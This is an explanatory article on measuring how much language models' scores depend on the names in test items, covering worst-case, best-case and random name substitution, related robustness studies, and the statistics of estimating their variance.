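# Measuring how much a language model's score depends on names: worst-case, best-case and random name substitution

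## What it means for a score to depend on names

Name substitution tests how much a language model's results depend on the particular names in a test set. The tester replaces every mention of a named person, company or place in a test item with another name of the same kind, changes nothing else and runs the model again. *What's in a Name?* (Balasubramanian, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from paraphrase detection, where a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The first sentence describes a woman called Magner, who is chief operating officer of a consumer group and sits on Facebook's management committee. The second repeats this with "She" in place of her name and "consumer unit" in place of "consumer group". The model correctly identifies the two as paraphrases, but when Facebook is replaced with Microsoft in both sentences, its answer changes to "not a paraphrase".

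Facebook is almost certainly a substitute already. The Star's *Citigroup names top female exec to run consumer unit* (2003), a news story from August of that year, has nearly the same wording about Marjorie Magner, but the company is Citigroup, and Facebook did not exist until 2004. The example therefore probably compares two substitutes with each other. This doesn't weaken the example, because whether two sentences are paraphrases depends on how they relate to each other, not on whether they are true.

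### The invariance assumption

Let x(n) be a test item containing the name n, y(n) its correct answer, and f(x(n)) the model's prediction. The invariance assumption is that if y(n) = y(m), then f(x(n)) should equal f(x(m)). In other words, changing the name should not change the prediction if it does not change the correct answer. When the answer contains the name, as when a question asks who resigned, two answers count as equal if they match after the tester replaces n with m.

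*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turns the same idea into a general check for language software, the invariance test, in which a tester changes an input without changing its correct label and expects the prediction to stay the same. One application is detecting duplicate questions on the website Quora. Replacing Hillary Clinton with Nicole Perez in both questions of a pair should not change the prediction. Replacing Donald Trump with John Green in only one question makes the two questions different, so the prediction should then be "not a duplicate". The assumption therefore applies only if the correct answer stays the same after the name changes, and a tester has to check that it does.

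An invariance test only compares predictions with each other, so the tester can run it without an answer key. The tester needs the correct answers to find the most harmful name, because harm here means a worse match with them.

One can dispute whether invariance is always a fair demand. Knowledge of Facebook or Microsoft doesn't help with the Magner pair. But a text may mention Obama in one sentence and "the president" in the next, and a model that learned the connection in training can legitimately use it to infer that they are the same man. Replacing "Obama" with an invented surname removes that clue, even when the text alone is still enough to identify him. The assumption therefore requires a model to work from the text, and a model can fail to meet this standard even when the background knowledge it uses is true.

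### Names, models and tasks

Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, define named entities as phrases that contain the names of persons, organisations and locations. Their example sentence, in which a U.N. official called Ekeus heads for Baghdad, names an organisation, a person and a location. They add a fourth class for all other entities, including adjectives such as "Italian" and events such as the 1000 Lakes Rally.

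For substitution, the entity type is the class within which the tester exchanges names. It usually has to be narrower than a broad category such as "location". Iraq and Baghdad are both locations, but exchanging them turns "the mayor of Baghdad" into "the mayor of Iraq", which makes no sense. Balasubramanian and colleagues worked with companies, countries, and persons of the same gender. They think the right class depends on the task and that a human can easily supply it. The candidate pool is the list of replacement names, such as the Fortune 500 for companies or 58 infrequent country names.

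The test set consists of items held back from training. Each item has a gold label, which is the answer counted as correct, usually because human annotators chose it.

The models of 2020 were mostly based on BERT, a neural network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained in two steps. In pre-training, the network processed English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a corpus of books (800 million words) and learned, among other things, to predict pieces of words that the researchers had hidden at random. Fine-tuning then adjusted all the parameters using labelled examples of a single task, so each task had its own model. Names can affect a model's predictions through either step. For instance, if a company's name occurs mostly in sentence pairs that are not paraphrases in the fine-tuning data, the model could become more likely to classify other pairs containing that name as non-paraphrases.

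The usual practice today is to prompt one large general model without training it for the task. Balasubramanian and colleagues fine-tuned a grammar-correction model on 34,308 sentences, whereas *Ungrammatical-syntax-based In-context Example Selection for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) uses the same sentences only as a pool of demonstrations for the prompt. The names in a prompt's instructions and demonstrations may also influence the model's answers, so a tester should hold them fixed. If the model's output involves random sampling, its answer may also change between two runs with the same name. A tester therefore needs to know how often the answer flips when the name stays Facebook before reading much into a flip between Facebook and Microsoft.

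The 2020 experiments covered four tasks.

Paraphrase detection uses pairs of sentences from online news that annotators had marked as equivalent in meaning or not. Balasubramanian and colleagues classify it as natural language inference, which normally means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The data came from the *GLUE* benchmark (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which lists the task under similarity and paraphrase.

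In grammatical error correction, the model rewrites a faulty sentence, for example turning "I follows his advices" into "I followed his advice" (University of Cambridge, *Building Educational Applications 2019 Shared Task*, 2019). The 2020 paper identifies its corpus as LOCNESS, a set of essays by native English students, but the sentence counts it reports match the training and development parts of a larger collection written mostly by learners of English.

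Coreference resolution is the task of finding all the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing and grouping them into clusters. The model came from *BERT for Coreference Resolution* (Joshi and colleagues, 2019), and the documents came from OntoNotes, a standard annotated collection.

In extractive question answering, the model gets a passage and a question and must answer with a stretch of words from the passage. The dataset is *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which has 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. About 13% of the classified answers are people's names, so a substitution will often change the wording of the gold answer too.

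For each task, Balasubramanian and colleagues kept only the test items with a name of the relevant type.

| Task | Names exchanged | Items kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection | Companies | 218 sentence pairs | F1 |
| Grammatical error correction | Persons | 328 sentences | F0.5 |
| Grammatical error correction | Countries | 82 sentences | F0.5 |
| Coreference resolution | Persons | 210 documents | F1 on the clusters with the replaced name |
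| Extractive question answering | Persons | Questions that name a person | F1 on the words of the answer |

### How the scores work

Suppose a test set has 100 sentence pairs, of which 60 are paraphrases. A model marks 50 pairs as paraphrases and is right about 45 of them. It has missed 15 paraphrases and correctly rejected 35 of the 40 other pairs.

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, here (45 + 35)/100 = 80%. Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are correct, 45/50 = 90%. Recall is the share of the true positives that the model found, 45/60 = 75%. The F score combines the last two, and in the general form that Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder print it is

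F_β = (β² + 1) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall).

This gives F1 = 81.8% with β = 1 and F0.5 = 86.5% with β = 0.5, which weights precision more than recall. Swapping the precision and recall values would leave F1 at 81.8% and lower F0.5 to 77.6%.

One flipped prediction can change accuracy and F1 by different amounts. If a new company name turns one of the 45 correct "paraphrase" answers into a miss, accuracy drops to 79% and F1 to 80.7%. If the new name instead turns a correct rejection into a false alarm, accuracy still drops to 79%, but F1 drops only to 81.1%. F1 is calculated from counts over the whole test set rather than by averaging scores for single items, which matters when a procedure picks names item by item.

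A program with no skill can also have a high F1 and perfect invariance to names. In the paraphrase corpus, 68% of the pairs are positive, which is why Wang and colleagues report accuracy as well as F1. On a test set with that balance, a program that always answered "paraphrase" would reach an F1 of 81%, and its answers would never change with the name.

The other tasks count different things. Error correction counts edits, and a model's edit earns credit only if it changes the same words to the same correction as the annotators' edit. If the annotators changed "look at" to "watch" in "I often look at TV", a model that proposes "see" gets no credit. *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (2026) explains why the field counts edits and prefers F0.5. Most words in a corrected sentence are copied from the original, so overall similarity to the gold sentence is a poor guide. A system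 should also suggest a correction only when it is fairly sure, so a false alarm is worse than an omission.

The standard coreference score is the average of three F1 measures over all clusters in a document. Balasubramanian and colleagues score only the gold clusters that contain the replaced name, because the many other clusters in a long document would dilute the effect of the change. Their coreference figures are therefore hard to compare with published ones on the same data. In question answering, F1 measures the overlap in words between the predicted and the gold answer. If the model predicts "Coke" and the gold answer is "Thomas Coke", precision is 100%, recall is 50% and F1 is 67%.

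### Making a consistent substitution

Before replacing any names one has to find them. For the paraphrase data, Balasubramanian and colleagues ran an automatic tagger from the software library spaCy and then corrected its output by hand; for coreference they relied on the annotations in OntoNotes. What comes next is easiest to see on an invented passage:

> Laura Bennett told the board on Monday that she would resign. Bennett's deputy, Tom Hale, said that Laura had warned him in May.

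Suppose that the draw from the pool is Denise Okafor. The passage becomes:

> Denise Okafor told the board on Monday that she would resign. Okafor's deputy, Tom Hale, said that Denise had warned him in May.

All three mentions of the woman change together. A new full name replaces her full name, the new surname replaces her surname, and the new first name replaces her first name. Tom Hale's name and every pronoun stay the same.

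If the tester had changed only the first mention, the second sentence would be about the deputy of a different person called Bennett, and the gold clusters for coreference would be wrong. If the name drawn had been Mark Okafor, "she" would no longer fit. A coreference model might then reasonably link "she" to someone else, and a grammar model might change "she" to "he" and be marked down for a sensible edit. In either case, the score would fall because of the tester's mistake.

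To keep gender fixed, Balasubramanian and colleagues used separate lists of 4,018 female and 3,437 male first names, along with 151,670 surnames. They removed every name that occurs in the training data and combined the rest into about 250 full names. When they could not tell whether a name in a coreference document was a first name or a surname, they replaced it with a surname. In one of their printed examples, a learner's sentence for error correction, they replaced the first name Penny with the surname Bujalski alone, which also changes the sentence's tone.

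A more recent paper, *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026), also uses one replacement for all mentions of a name and matches its gender to the pronouns. The new name must not already occur in the sentence. In the passage above, this would rule out a second Tom Hale. It is just as wise to avoid a Denise Hale, since "Hale's deputy, Tom Hale" would confuse even a human reader. Other words may change only where grammar requires it, so "an Amazon office" becomes "a Google office". The result may be factually false as long as it is grammatical and plausible for the type. The new name must also sound unlike the old one because the paper tests speech models, but a test on written text doesn't need this rule.

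Nicknames and abbreviations are harder to replace. The first sentence of the Magner pair adds that she is "known as Marge", so a tester who replaced her name instead of the company's would also need a new nickname to match.

By substituting names in this way, a tester can compute three scores for the same model and test set. For the worst-case score, the tester searches the pool and gives each item the name, among those tried, that hurts the model most. For the best-case score, the tester gives each item the name that helps most. For the random score, the tester replaces each name with a single random draw from the pool.

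## Searching for the worst and best name in each sentence

Balasubramanian and colleagues find the most harmful and the most helpful names by trial and error. This takes many runs of the model but no access to its internal workings.

### The algorithm

Their Algorithm 1 takes a test set D, a candidate pool V, a metric M that compares a prediction with the gold answer, and a search budget B, which is the number of replacements to try on each item. They used B = 50 in all but one experiment. For each item, consisting of a text x and its gold answer y, the tester does the following:

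1. Set the lowest score so far to infinity and the highest to minus infinity, so that the first real score will replace both.
2. Draw B names at random from V.
3. Take the first of these names, n, and put it in place of the original name. This gives a new text x′.
4. Run the model G on x′ and compute the score M(G(x′), y).
5. If the score is below the lowest so far, record it and store x′ as the worst version. If it is above the highest so far, record it and store x′ as the best version.
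6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the other names. Then add the worst version to the worst-case set and the best version to the best-case set, each with the answer y.

At the end, the tester has two new test sets, each as long as the original, and computes the model's score on both. The search is simple but slow. For the 218 sentence pairs in the paraphrase experiment, it takes 218 × 50 = 10,900 runs of the model.

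The pseudocode leaves the gold answer y unchanged, so the tester has to update y if it contains the name. In error correction, the tester also has to shift the positions of the gold edits if the new name has more words than the old one.

The pseudocode also handles only one name per item, but one test sentence mentions both Greece and Bulgaria, which the researchers replaced with Oman and Venezuela. A pool of 58 countries gives 58 × 57 = 3,306 ways to fill two slots with different names, and 50 draws cover at most 1.5% of them. Even for a single slot, the search may not try every name. Balasubramanian and colleagues write that they repeat the draw "with replacement of names". If they mean that the same name can be drawn twice, 50 draws from 58 countries would produce only about 34 different names on average.

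### A worked example

Suppose that a tester wants to probe an error-correction model with a pool of four countries and a budget of four. The test set consists of three invented sentences:

- **A.** She have lived in Italy since two years. (Gold edits: "has", "for")
- **B.** Last summer I go to Portugal with my sister. (Gold edit: "went")
- **C.** My uncle live in Greece and work at a hotel. (Gold edits: "lives", "works")

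If the model makes c correct edits and w wrong ones and misses m, the F0.5 formula becomes

F0.5 = 1.25c / (1.25c + w + 0.25m).

Balasubramanian and colleagues do not explain how they score a single sentence, so the example assumes that M is this formula applied to one sentence. For simplicity, each name comes up once, in the same order for all three sentences. Each table cell shows c/w/m, then the score.

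| Sentence | Kenya | Peru | Oman | Chile | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/0/0: 1.00 | 1/0/1: 0.83 | 0/0/2: 0 | 1/2/1: 0.36 | Oman | Kenya |
| B | 0/0/1: 0 | 1/0/0: 1.00 | 1/0/0: 1.00 | 0/1/1: 0 | Kenya | Peru |
| C | 2/0/0: 1.00 | 2/0/0: 1.00 | 2/0/0: 1.00 | 2/0/0: 1.00 | Kenya | Kenya |

For sentence A, the tester tries Kenya first, so it starts as both the worst and the best name. Peru scores lower and becomes the worst, then Oman scores lower still and replaces it. With Chile, the model writes "She has lived in Chile since the two year", which contains one correct edit and two wrong ones. Its score of 0.36 is neither a new low nor a new high, so the tester discards this version.

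The worst-case set contains A with Oman, B with Kenya and C with Kenya. Across these three sentences, the model makes two correct edits and no wrong ones, and misses three. Its worst-case score is 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.75) = 76.9%. In the best-case set it makes all five edits correctly and scores 100%, so the worst-best spread is 23.1 points. Stability is one in three because only C's correction stays the same, apart from the name, under all four replacements.

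### Consequences of choosing item by item

Kenya is the most helpful name for sentence A and the most harmful for sentence B. The worst-case score therefore describes a test set in which every sentence happens to contain a bad name for that sentence and that model. It isn't the score for any particular name, and it doesn't predict how the model would do on a set of texts about Kenya.

The algorithm tries the original name only if it is drawn from the pool. If Italy had been worse for sentence A than all four candidates, the "worst" version would have scored higher than the original. The original score therefore need not lie between the worst and best scores, although it did in every experiment for which Balasubramanian and colleagues reported all three.

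A new name replaces the current one only if its score is strictly lower, for the worst case, or strictly higher, for the best case, so the name drawn first is kept when scores tie. All four names score the same on sentence C, so the version with Kenya, which was drawn first, goes into both sets. Ties matter a lot in paraphrase detection, where a prediction is either right or wrong. Any pair whose prediction never changes enters both sets with the same randomly drawn name. Such pairs make up most of the worst-case set for that task, and the whole difference between the two sets comes from the remaining pairs.

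Ties can also hide differences that affect the final score. The model scores 0 on sentence B with both Kenya and Chile, but with Kenya it only misses an edit, while with Chile it also makes a wrong one. F0.5 over a whole test set weights a wrong edit four times as heavily as a missed one. With Chile in all three sentences, the model would have made three correct edits and three wrong ones and missed two, for a score of 51.7%. That is far below the "worst-case" score of 76.9%, which comes from picking the lowest score for each sentence separately.

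For error correction, the algorithm only approximates the lowest and highest scores the tried names could produce. Choosing names separately for each pair does find the exact extremes in paraphrase detection, because each pair counts as one right or wrong answer and turning a right answer into a wrong one can never raise F1.

### The results for BERT

These experiments date from 2020 and are now of historical interest. The scores below are F1 for paraphrase detection and coreference, and F0.5 for error correction.

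| Task and names | Pool | Items | Original | Worst | Best | Spread | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, companies | Fortune 500 | 218 pairs | 84.82 | 79.90 | 90.03 | 10.13 | 86.8% |
| Error correction, persons | About 250 generated names | 328 sentences | 50.93 | 36.51 | 58.32 | 21.81 | 75% |
| Error correction, countries | 58 infrequent countries | 82 sentences | 47.87 | 32.12 | 51.47 | 19.35 | 63.4% |
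| Coreference, persons | Names generated in a similar way | 210 documents | 76.47 | 60.91 | 87.85 | 26.94 | 12.86% |

The paraphrase model was the least sensitive of the four. Its prediction changed for about 29 of the 218 pairs under at least one of the names tried, and these pairs account for the whole 10-point spread. The companies were well known, so rare names can't explain the changes. In one pair, the first sentence says that workers accuse Goldman of "reverse age discrimination" over a change in retirement benefits, and the second says that Goldman was sued when it changed them. The annotators did not count this as a paraphrase. The model agreed when the company was Goldman, but predicted a paraphrase when Novell replaced it.

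In error correction, the worst names lowered the model's score by 14 points for persons and 16 for countries, from an original score of around 50. In the sentence about Greece and Bulgaria, the model correctly left the verb in "relies merely on tourism" alone. When the countries were Oman and Venezuela, it changed "relies" to "rely", even though the nearest name was five words away. Only 82 sentences contained countries, so a few edits can change the country score by several points.

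The BERT model for this task predicts an edit for each word in a sentence. Its designers intended it to make several passes over a sentence, but Balasubramanian and colleagues ran only one to simplify the evaluation. In the preprint of their paper, they also tested a model that writes out the corrected sentence from beginning to end and has a mechanism for copying words from the input. With changed person names, its score went from 42.3 to 36.7 in the worst case and 45.24 in the best. The spread is 8.5 points, compared with 21.8 for the BERT model. Two models doing the same task can therefore differ greatly in how much names affect them, although the less sensitive model also corrected sentences less well.

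The best names raised the score above the original on every task, by amounts ranging from 3.6 points for countries to 11.4 for coreference. Balasubramanian and colleagues took this as a hint that replacing names could make a model more accurate in use. The best-case score doesn't show that, because the search uses the gold answers to find the helpful names, and a user doesn't have them.

### Why coreference looks the most extreme

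Only 27 of the 210 documents kept their predicted clusters under all the names tried. In one broadcast transcript, the model correctly linked "Chris Hill our ambassador" with "he", but when the ambassador's name became Sam Rusnock, it added "Speaker Gingrich", a different man, to the cluster. In another transcript, it lost a whole cluster when "Sydnie Rabaut" replaced "Arianna Huffington". On average, changing a name altered two clusters, and in one document it altered almost 17.

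Balasubramanian and colleagues find this especially surprising because coreference is mainly a task about named entities. But a large part of the low stability probably comes from the length of the items. A paraphrase item requires one yes-or-no decision, whereas a coreference item is a whole document in which the model must make many decisions about which expressions refer to the same thing. If any one decision changes, the document counts as unstable. Suppose a document requires 40 independent decisions, each with a 95% chance of staying the same under all the names tried. The document would then be stable only about 13% of the time (0.95^40). Real decisions about the same text aren't independent, but the calculation shows that few documents may be stable even when single decisions are highly stable.

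Scoring only the gold clusters that contain the replaced name widens the gap in F1. If a document has ten clusters of equal size and a new name ruins one of them, the score for that cluster falls to zero, while the score for the whole document falls by about a tenth.

Coreference doesn't stand out when measured by the drop from the original score to the worst-case score. It lost 15.6 points, about the same as error correction with countries, which lost a larger share of its original score.

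A later experiment with much shorter items also found far fewer changes. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) used coreference items, each with a text, one pronoun and two candidates for the person it refers to. In about 100 of them, they replaced names with names from regions that are probably rare in training data, and sometimes changed common nouns as well. BERT's answers switched between right and wrong in 8% of cases, and those of GPT-5, a far newer model, in 6%. These figures are lower than in 2020 both because the items were shorter and because the experiment tried only one change per item instead of searching for the worst and best names.

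Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that stability should be a required measure for coreference models, alongside accuracy. Stability would work well for comparing two models on the same documents with the same names and budget. It is much harder to compare the 12.86% for coreference with the 86.8% for paraphrase detection.

### The exception: question answering

The preprint also includes an experiment that is not in the workshop paper. Balasubramanian and colleagues took questions from SQuAD that mention a person, replaced the name in both the question and the passage, and ran a BERT model on the result. F1 went from 82.0 to 81.9. They describe the model as completely robust to these changes.

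They tried only 10 names per question here instead of 50, so the search was less likely to find a rare harmful name. The 81.9 is presumably the worst-case score, since limiting the number of names to search would make little sense otherwise, but they don't say so, and they give no best-case score. Still, if a sizeable share of the questions had depended on the name, trying even ten names should have changed the score by more than a tenth of a point.

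This may be because the same new name appears in both the question and the passage, so the model can match the two and look for the answer nearby without any prior information about the person. Balasubramanian and colleagues did not test this explanation. The result still shows that fine-tuning BERT doesn't by itself make the model sensitive to names, and that the task matters too.

### An attack on name recognisers

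Other researchers have searched for harmful names using different rules, which affect what the final number means. In *Breaking BERT*, Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021) attacked models for named entity recognition, which find the names in a text and label each as a person, a location and so on. For every name the model had originally labelled correctly, they drew 50 random candidates from the names of the same type in the data. To remove candidates that changed the sentence's meaning too much, they used a separate neural network to rate how similar the new sentence was to the original, and kept only candidates with a rating of at least 0.8.

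The attack counted as a success if the model mislabelled any of the remaining candidates. When it mislabelled several, Dirkson and colleagues kept the one whose sentence was most similar to the original, whereas Algorithm 1 picks the name with the lowest score. Their method also has no best case, because it excludes names that the model labelled wrongly at the start.

They fine-tuned three BERT models for each dataset and averaged the results. The attack succeeded on 97.5% of the correctly labelled names in CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news, and on 89.5% in W-NUT 2017, a collection of online discussions with many unusual names. On two biomedical datasets of disease and chemical names, it succeeded more than 99% of the time. BERT variants trained on biomedical and scientific text did no better. In the news data, most errors were wrong types, such as a location labelled as a person.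 In the online discussions, the models more often missed the name entirely.

These figures look much worse than those for the other tasks. A recogniser that found 90% of the names in the original news sentences would find only about 2% after an attack with a 97.5% success rate. But the name itself is legitimate evidence in this task, since "Japan" strongly suggests a location in almost any sentence. Replacing the name removes that evidence, and the context may not make up for it. In "She talked about Jordan", for example, Jordan could be a person or a country.

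Dirkson and colleagues conclude that BERT models can't identify names from the context alone. The attack's success rate doesn't establish this, because the attacker can try up to 50 names and needs only one to cause an error. If a model failed on 7% of the candidates for each name, independently of one another, 50 attempts would break about 97% of its predictions, even though the model would handle most new names correctly.

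Some of the replacements were also doubtful. "Location" is a broad type, and in one sentence the village of Tavildara in Tajikistan replaced the U.S. In other cases the new name was just the old one in capitals, such as "NEW YORK" for "New York". The model did make an error in these cases, but it concerns capitalization more than the choice of name. However, human judges found no significant loss of grammatical quality, so awkward sentences are unlikely to explain the high success rate.

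### ENTRE: stopping at the first mistake

Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023), in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, applied a search to relation extraction. In this task, a model gets a sentence with two marked expressions, usually names, and chooses the relation between them from a fixed list or answers that there is none. One sentence describes Arline Kercher as Kercher's mother, so the correct relation is parent and child. When the names were changed to Sanju Yadav and Matti Koistinen, the model LUKE answered that there was no relation, although the sentence still contained the word "mother".

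Wang and colleagues' method, ENTRE, takes the items that the model gets right, replaces the names in them with random ones of the same type, and runs the model again. It stops changing an item once the model gets it wrong and repeats the process on the rest, up to 200 times. The replacements include 902,007 names of people and 24,933 names of organisations from Wikipedia. They wanted a large pool because the test set they used, TACRED, has little variety. Its 15,509 items have only 420 different expressions as the first member of the pair.

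ENTRE stops at the first harmful name, whereas Algorithm 1 always uses its whole budget. If each item is scored as right or wrong, stopping early saves time without changing the result, because a wrong answer can't score any lower. But F1 in relation extraction ignores correct "no relation" answers and penalizes some mistakes more than others. A model that overlooks a relation has one missed answer, but one that predicts the wrong relation has both a missed answer and a false alarm. ENTRE keeps the first mistake it finds, so it may not find the lowest possible F1.

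Like the attack on name recognisers, ENTRE can only lower the score. It leaves out items that the model got wrong with the original names, so it produces no best-case set from which to compute a worst-best spread. Wang and colleagues also describe a faster version that skips all items whose correct answer is "no relation". This version cuts evaluation time by 90%, but it can't find names that make the model predict a relation where none exists.

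LUKE's F1 fell from 72.7 on TACRED to 45.0 after the replacements, and a second model, IRE, fell from 74.6 to 49.3. LUKE's relative drop is 38%, although Wang and colleagues report 44%. Some of the difference in F1 could come from the removal of test items rather than the change of names. More than 10% of the original items had mistakes in the marking of names, and the researchers were left with 12,419 sentences after removing faulty items.

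Wang and colleagues released the sentences with their new names as a fixed benchmark called ENTRED. However, names that a search chose to lower one model's score are the worst case only for that model. Some of them may not lower a different model's score, so that model could score well above its own worst case on the benchmark.

### Choosing names without searching on the tested model

He, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, object that ENTRE constrains only the type of the new name, not its fit with the sentence. Their benchmark, DREB, searches for names without running the tested model. They train a separate network to predict the relation from the two names alone, then prefer replacement names that give this network little help in predicting the correct relation. From several such versions of each test item, they keep the one rated most natural by GPT-2, an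 older language model.

On TACRED, LUKE went from 70.82 with the original names to 44.40 with the new ones, and IRE from 71.27 to 50.94. LUKE's loss of 26 points is close to its loss of 28 under ENTRE, although the set-ups are not identical. A tester can therefore cause a large drop by choosing names that break the associations in the training data, without trying up to 200 replacements on the model itself. Because every model is tested on the same names, their scores are also easier to compare than scores from separate searches.

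Newer tests may also substitute names without selecting harmful ones. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tests recent large language models on 508 multiple-choice questions about scenes in which people may be only pretending to be polite. The researchers renamed the characters using two fixed lists and left the dialogue and relationships unchanged. Four of the five models lost between 3.54 and 9.74 points of accuracy on average, while the other kept its accuracy.

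## Random substitution and the variance it estimates

Random substitution picks names without regard to their effect on the model, but the names in a single copy of the test set could still raise or lower the score by chance. The tester therefore makes K copies with independent draws, scores the model on each, and reports the mean of the K scores and their standard deviation, called the random-substitution deviation.

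### Ten copies of the 2020 test sets

Balasubramanian and colleagues made ten such copies for three of their tasks and ran the BERT models on them, using the same metrics as in the search.

| Task and names | Original | Mean of ten copies | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, companies | 84.82 | 85.53 | 0.54 |
| Error correction, persons | 50.93 | 49.96 | 1.05 |
| Coreference, persons | 76.47 | 76.37 | 1.04 |

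Every original score is within 1.4 standard deviations of the mean, so the original names are much like another random draw. If the models had relied mainly on knowledge of the particular people and companies in these texts, the original scores would have been well above the random ones. For error correction, the pool contained no names from the training data, yet substituting them lowered the model's score by only about one point on average.

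The small differences may still be real. The mean of ten copies has a standard error of s/√10, where s is the standard deviation of the copies. This is 0.17 points for paraphrase detection and 0.33 for error correction, so the original scores are about four and three standard errors from the means. The original names probably gave the first model a slightly lower score than random names would on average, and the second a slightly higher one, but a single random draw often differs from the mean by this much.

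The mean can stay close to the original score even when names change the results on many documents. In coreference it moved by only 0.1 points because gains on some documents cancelled losses on others. Just 13% of the documents had kept the same clusters under all the names tried in the search.

### Why the deviation estimates a variance

The derivation is simplest for accuracy, which is an average over items. Suppose the model always gives the same answer to the same text, and let p_i be the share of names in the pool for which it answers item i correctly. If the tester draws a name at random, the result on item i is 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise.

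The expected accuracy on a test set of n items is therefore the average of the p_i. The mean accuracy over K copies estimates this average, which is the accuracy the model would have if the tester tried every name on every item.

A result that is 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise has variance p_i(1 − p_i). When the tester draws the names independently, the variances of the items add up. Accuracy is the sum of the results divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², so

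Var(accuracy) = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / n².

An item adds to the variance only if the model gets it right with some names and wrong with others. Its contribution is largest, at 0.25, when half the names in the pool lead to a right answer.

On a hypothetical test set of 100 items, a model gets 80 right with any name and 8 wrong with any name. Of the other 12, it gets each of six right with half the names and each of the other six right with 90% of the names. The expected accuracy is (80 + 3 + 5.4)/100 = 88.4%. The item variances sum to 6 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.09 = 2.04, so the standard deviation of the accuracy is √2.04/100, or 1.43 percentage points.

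Applying the binomial formula to the overall accuracy, instead of using the individual p_i, gives √(0.884 × 0.116/100), or 3.20 points, which is more than twice the right answer. The formula treats every item as equally likely to go wrong, but the model gets most items right or wrong whatever the name. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* found the same problem with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems built from templates with changing names and numbers. The binomial intervals were wider than the spread of scores over its 50 versions, probably because the chance of success differs from template to template.

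The model's prediction changed under at least one name in the search for about 29 of the 218 paraphrase pairs. If the model had got each of these right with half the names, the formula would give a standard deviation of √(29 × 0.25)/218, or 1.24 points. The reported standard deviation is 0.54 points, which the formula gives if each of the 29 pairs has the same outcome with about 95% of names. This calculation is rough, because the reported score is F1, which isn't an average over items, and because the 29 pairs surely differ from one another. But it suggests that for most of the unstable pairs, few names changed the prediction.

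### How precise ten copies are

The standard deviation of K scores is itself an estimate. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, its relative error is about 1/√(2(K − 1)), which is 24% for ten copies and 10% for fifty. The 95% confidence interval is 0.37 to 0.99 for the paraphrase figure of 0.54, and 0.72 to 1.92 for the error correction figure. The error correction figure is nearly twice the paraphrase figure, but ten copies are not quite enough to establish that the two differ.

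Computing the variance separately for each question can improve the estimate without making more copies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares two ways of measuring how much a score varies when a model answers the same questions several times. The first takes the variance of the K overall scores. The second computes the variance of the K results on each question, averages these variances over the questions, and divides by n. Both have the same expected value, but in a simulation with 100 questions, five runs and a 50% chance of success on each question, the variance of the first estimate was about 500 times that of the second. The advantage is smaller when the chance of success is further from 50%, and at 90% the ratio would be about 33.

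The same method works for names if they are drawn independently for each item. In the 100-item example, the tester could use ten copies to estimate the standard deviation with a relative error of about 5% instead of 24%. The tester only has to save the result for every item.

For an F score, the tester can instead build new test sets by choosing one of the ten copies at random for each item, then compute F1 on thousands of these sets without running the model again. The resulting standard deviation will be about 5% too small, because ten names vary slightly less than the whole pool does.

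Some researchers report the range from the lowest to the highest score, which is hard to interpret without knowing the number of copies, K, because the range tends to grow with K. For normally distributed scores, the expected range is 3.1 standard deviations with ten copies and 4.5 with fifty. With the standard deviation of 1.05 points for error correction, the expected ranges for the same model and pool would be 3.2 and 4.7 points, both far below that model's worst-best spread of 21.8 points.

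The best score from several random copies is also biased. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calculates how much a developer gains by submitting K variants of a model to a leaderboard and publishing only the top result. The expected gain is the standard deviation of the noise times the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, which is 1.54 for ten draws. Reporting only the best of ten random copies in error correction would therefore overstate the score by about 1.6 points.

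### A fresh name for each item or one name for all

Everything so far assumes that each item gets its own randomly drawn name. Balasubramanian and colleagues write only that they used randomly selected names, which suggests separate draws but doesn't confirm it. A tester could also draw one name, say Novell, put it into every item, and repeat this with other names, but that would measure something different.

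To see why, write the score on item i with name m as

score = μ + a_i + b_m + c_im.

Here μ is the overall average and a_i is the item effect, which is positive for easy items and negative for hard ones. The name effect b_m is how much name m raises or lowers the score on all items alike. The interaction c_im is the effect specific to name m in item i. The worked example of the search shows such an interaction, because Kenya was the most helpful country for one sentence and the most harmful for another.

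Let σ_b² be the variance of the name effects and σ_c² the variance of the interactions. The items are the same in every copy, so the item effects drop out of the comparison between copies. With fresh draws, each copy averages n independent name effects and n independent interactions, so the variance of its score is

(σ_b² + σ_c²) / n.

This is the earlier formula in another form, since σ_b² + σ_c² corresponds to the average of p_i(1 − p_i). With one shared name, every item in the copy has the same name effect, and averaging over items can't reduce it. The variance is then

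σ_b² + σ_c² / n.

Messing uses the same kind of model for prompt wording. In Messing's formula, only adding wordings reduces the variance due to wording, while adding either wordings or items reduces the variance of the interaction between the two.

Suppose that the name effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and the interactions one of 20 points. The score then has the following standard deviations:

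| Items | Fresh name for each item | One shared name |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.01 | 2.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 2.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 2.01 |

On a large test set with fresh draws, the random-substitution deviation is small even if some names are consistently worse than others. It therefore can't rule out that a model treats texts about one company worse than texts about another. The shared-name design can detect this. A tester who runs both can also separate the two components, because the difference between the two variances is σ_b²(1 − 1/n). With ten copies of each the difference would be very imprecise, so it takes many more names to find a modest name effect. (Balasubramanian and colleagues did look for names that hurt everywhere in error correction, and found none that did much.)

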